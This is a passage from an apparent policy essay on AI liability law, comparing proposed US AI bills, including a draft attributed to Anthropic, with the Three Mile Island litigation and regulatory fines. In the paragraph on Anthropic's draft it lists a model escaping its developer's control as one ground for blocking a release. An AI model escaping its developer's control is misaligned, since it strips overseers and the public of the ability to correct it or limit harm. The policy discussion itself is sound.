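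The bill would bar states from imposing new duties on AI developers concerning openness about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reports. It would preserve "generally applicable laws", which should include ordinary negligence claims. The Three Mile Island litigation is a reason to word that protection more precisely. Congress had told courts to apply state law to nuclear accidents, yet the Third Circuit replaced Pennsylvania's standard of care with federal limits. An AI developer could similarly argue that a jury that found its federally approved framework inadequate would be imposing a new safety duty. Weil told AXRP that any new regulation should expressly preserve tort claims.

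A separate group of senators is negotiating a duty of care that would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks. According to Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, the group had published no text by mid-September, though its draft would override state AI laws. If people could sue over a breach of that duty, a court would have a reason to consider the avoided disaster when deciding fault, which the Three Mile Island courts never did. Plaintiffs would still need a loss that the law compensates.

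In October a House Democrat proposed making it easier for people harmed by AI to sue developers, according to Law360's *House, Senate Dems Pitch Plans To Clamp Down On AI Harms*. A more limited House bill from June 2026, the *AI Incident Reporting Act*, would require certain developers to report incidents to the Commerce Department.

### Anthropic's proposals

The AI developer Anthropic has circulated a draft bill in Congress, and Politico published it in October. Under the bill, the government could block a model only if it posed an imminent risk of killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people or causing more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would also have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Outside evaluators, whom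 the developers could pay, would report such a risk within 72 hours.

Hashim (2026) argues in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that Anthropic's draft AI safety bill is much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and would arguably make dangerous releases harder to stop than they are today. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* that Anthropic has promised to rewrite part of the draft.

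After a contained incident, the word "imminent" would give the developer an easy defence. Once the developer had withdrawn the faulty version, it could say that the danger had passed, as it had at Three Mile Island by the end of April 1979. The FRONTIER Act's emergency orders would have the same weakness, since they also require an imminent risk.

In June 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, asked for a block on frontier AI until independent auditors had examined it, according to Insurance Business' *AI must be blocked until independently audited, says Anthropic chief*. That measure would apply before an accident, so it would not depend on finding an injured plaintiff.

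Anthropic's earlier position, set out in a 2024 letter about a California bill, was that a developer should be liable if "an actual catastrophic incident occurs" and its safety plan had fallen short of best practice. Developers would have faced almost no liability for near-catastrophes. Under a similar rule, the operator of Three Mile Island would have owed nothing, because the containment held. Weil also objected that the most serious catastrophes would leave nobody able to collect damages.

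### Fines instead of lawsuits

Matthew van der Merwe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and Markus Anderljung think lawsuits should play a smaller part. They see tort law mainly as a way to fill gaps until regulation arrives, and Weil's 2024 article was a reply to them. The Three Mile Island cases support their view in one respect, because a regulator can penalise dangerous conduct without proving that anyone was hurt.

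The fines in 1979 were too small. The NRC could charge at most $5,000 per violation per day, and a monthly cap cut the total from $717,000 to $155,000. The FRONTIER Act would allow up to $1 million per violation per day, 200 times as much. At that rate and with no monthly cap, the 1979 fines would have come to about $143 million, close to the $150 million expected cost of a 1-in-100 chance of a $15 billion disaster.

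The match is a coincidence, and a regulator might seek much less than the maximum. The fines would also punish broken rules rather than danger itself. The NRC could charge the operator over the open block valve only because a procedure already covered it. An AI developer that broke its published framework for months could likewise be fined, but one that followed the framework and reported on time might pay nothing, however close its system had come to disaster.

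Weil's case for liability is strongest for dangers that regulators don't yet understand, because they can't write rules against them. *Don't Let AI Developers Hire Their Own Referees* (Weil, 2026) also argues that auditors chosen by developers have a conflict of interest, whereas insurers would be risking their own capital. A regulator could partly avoid the need to write rules in advance if the law let it fine a developer for the expected harm from a near miss, even when the developer had broken no specific rule. It would face the same uncertain probabilities as Weil's juries, but it could act even if no family had a compensable loss.
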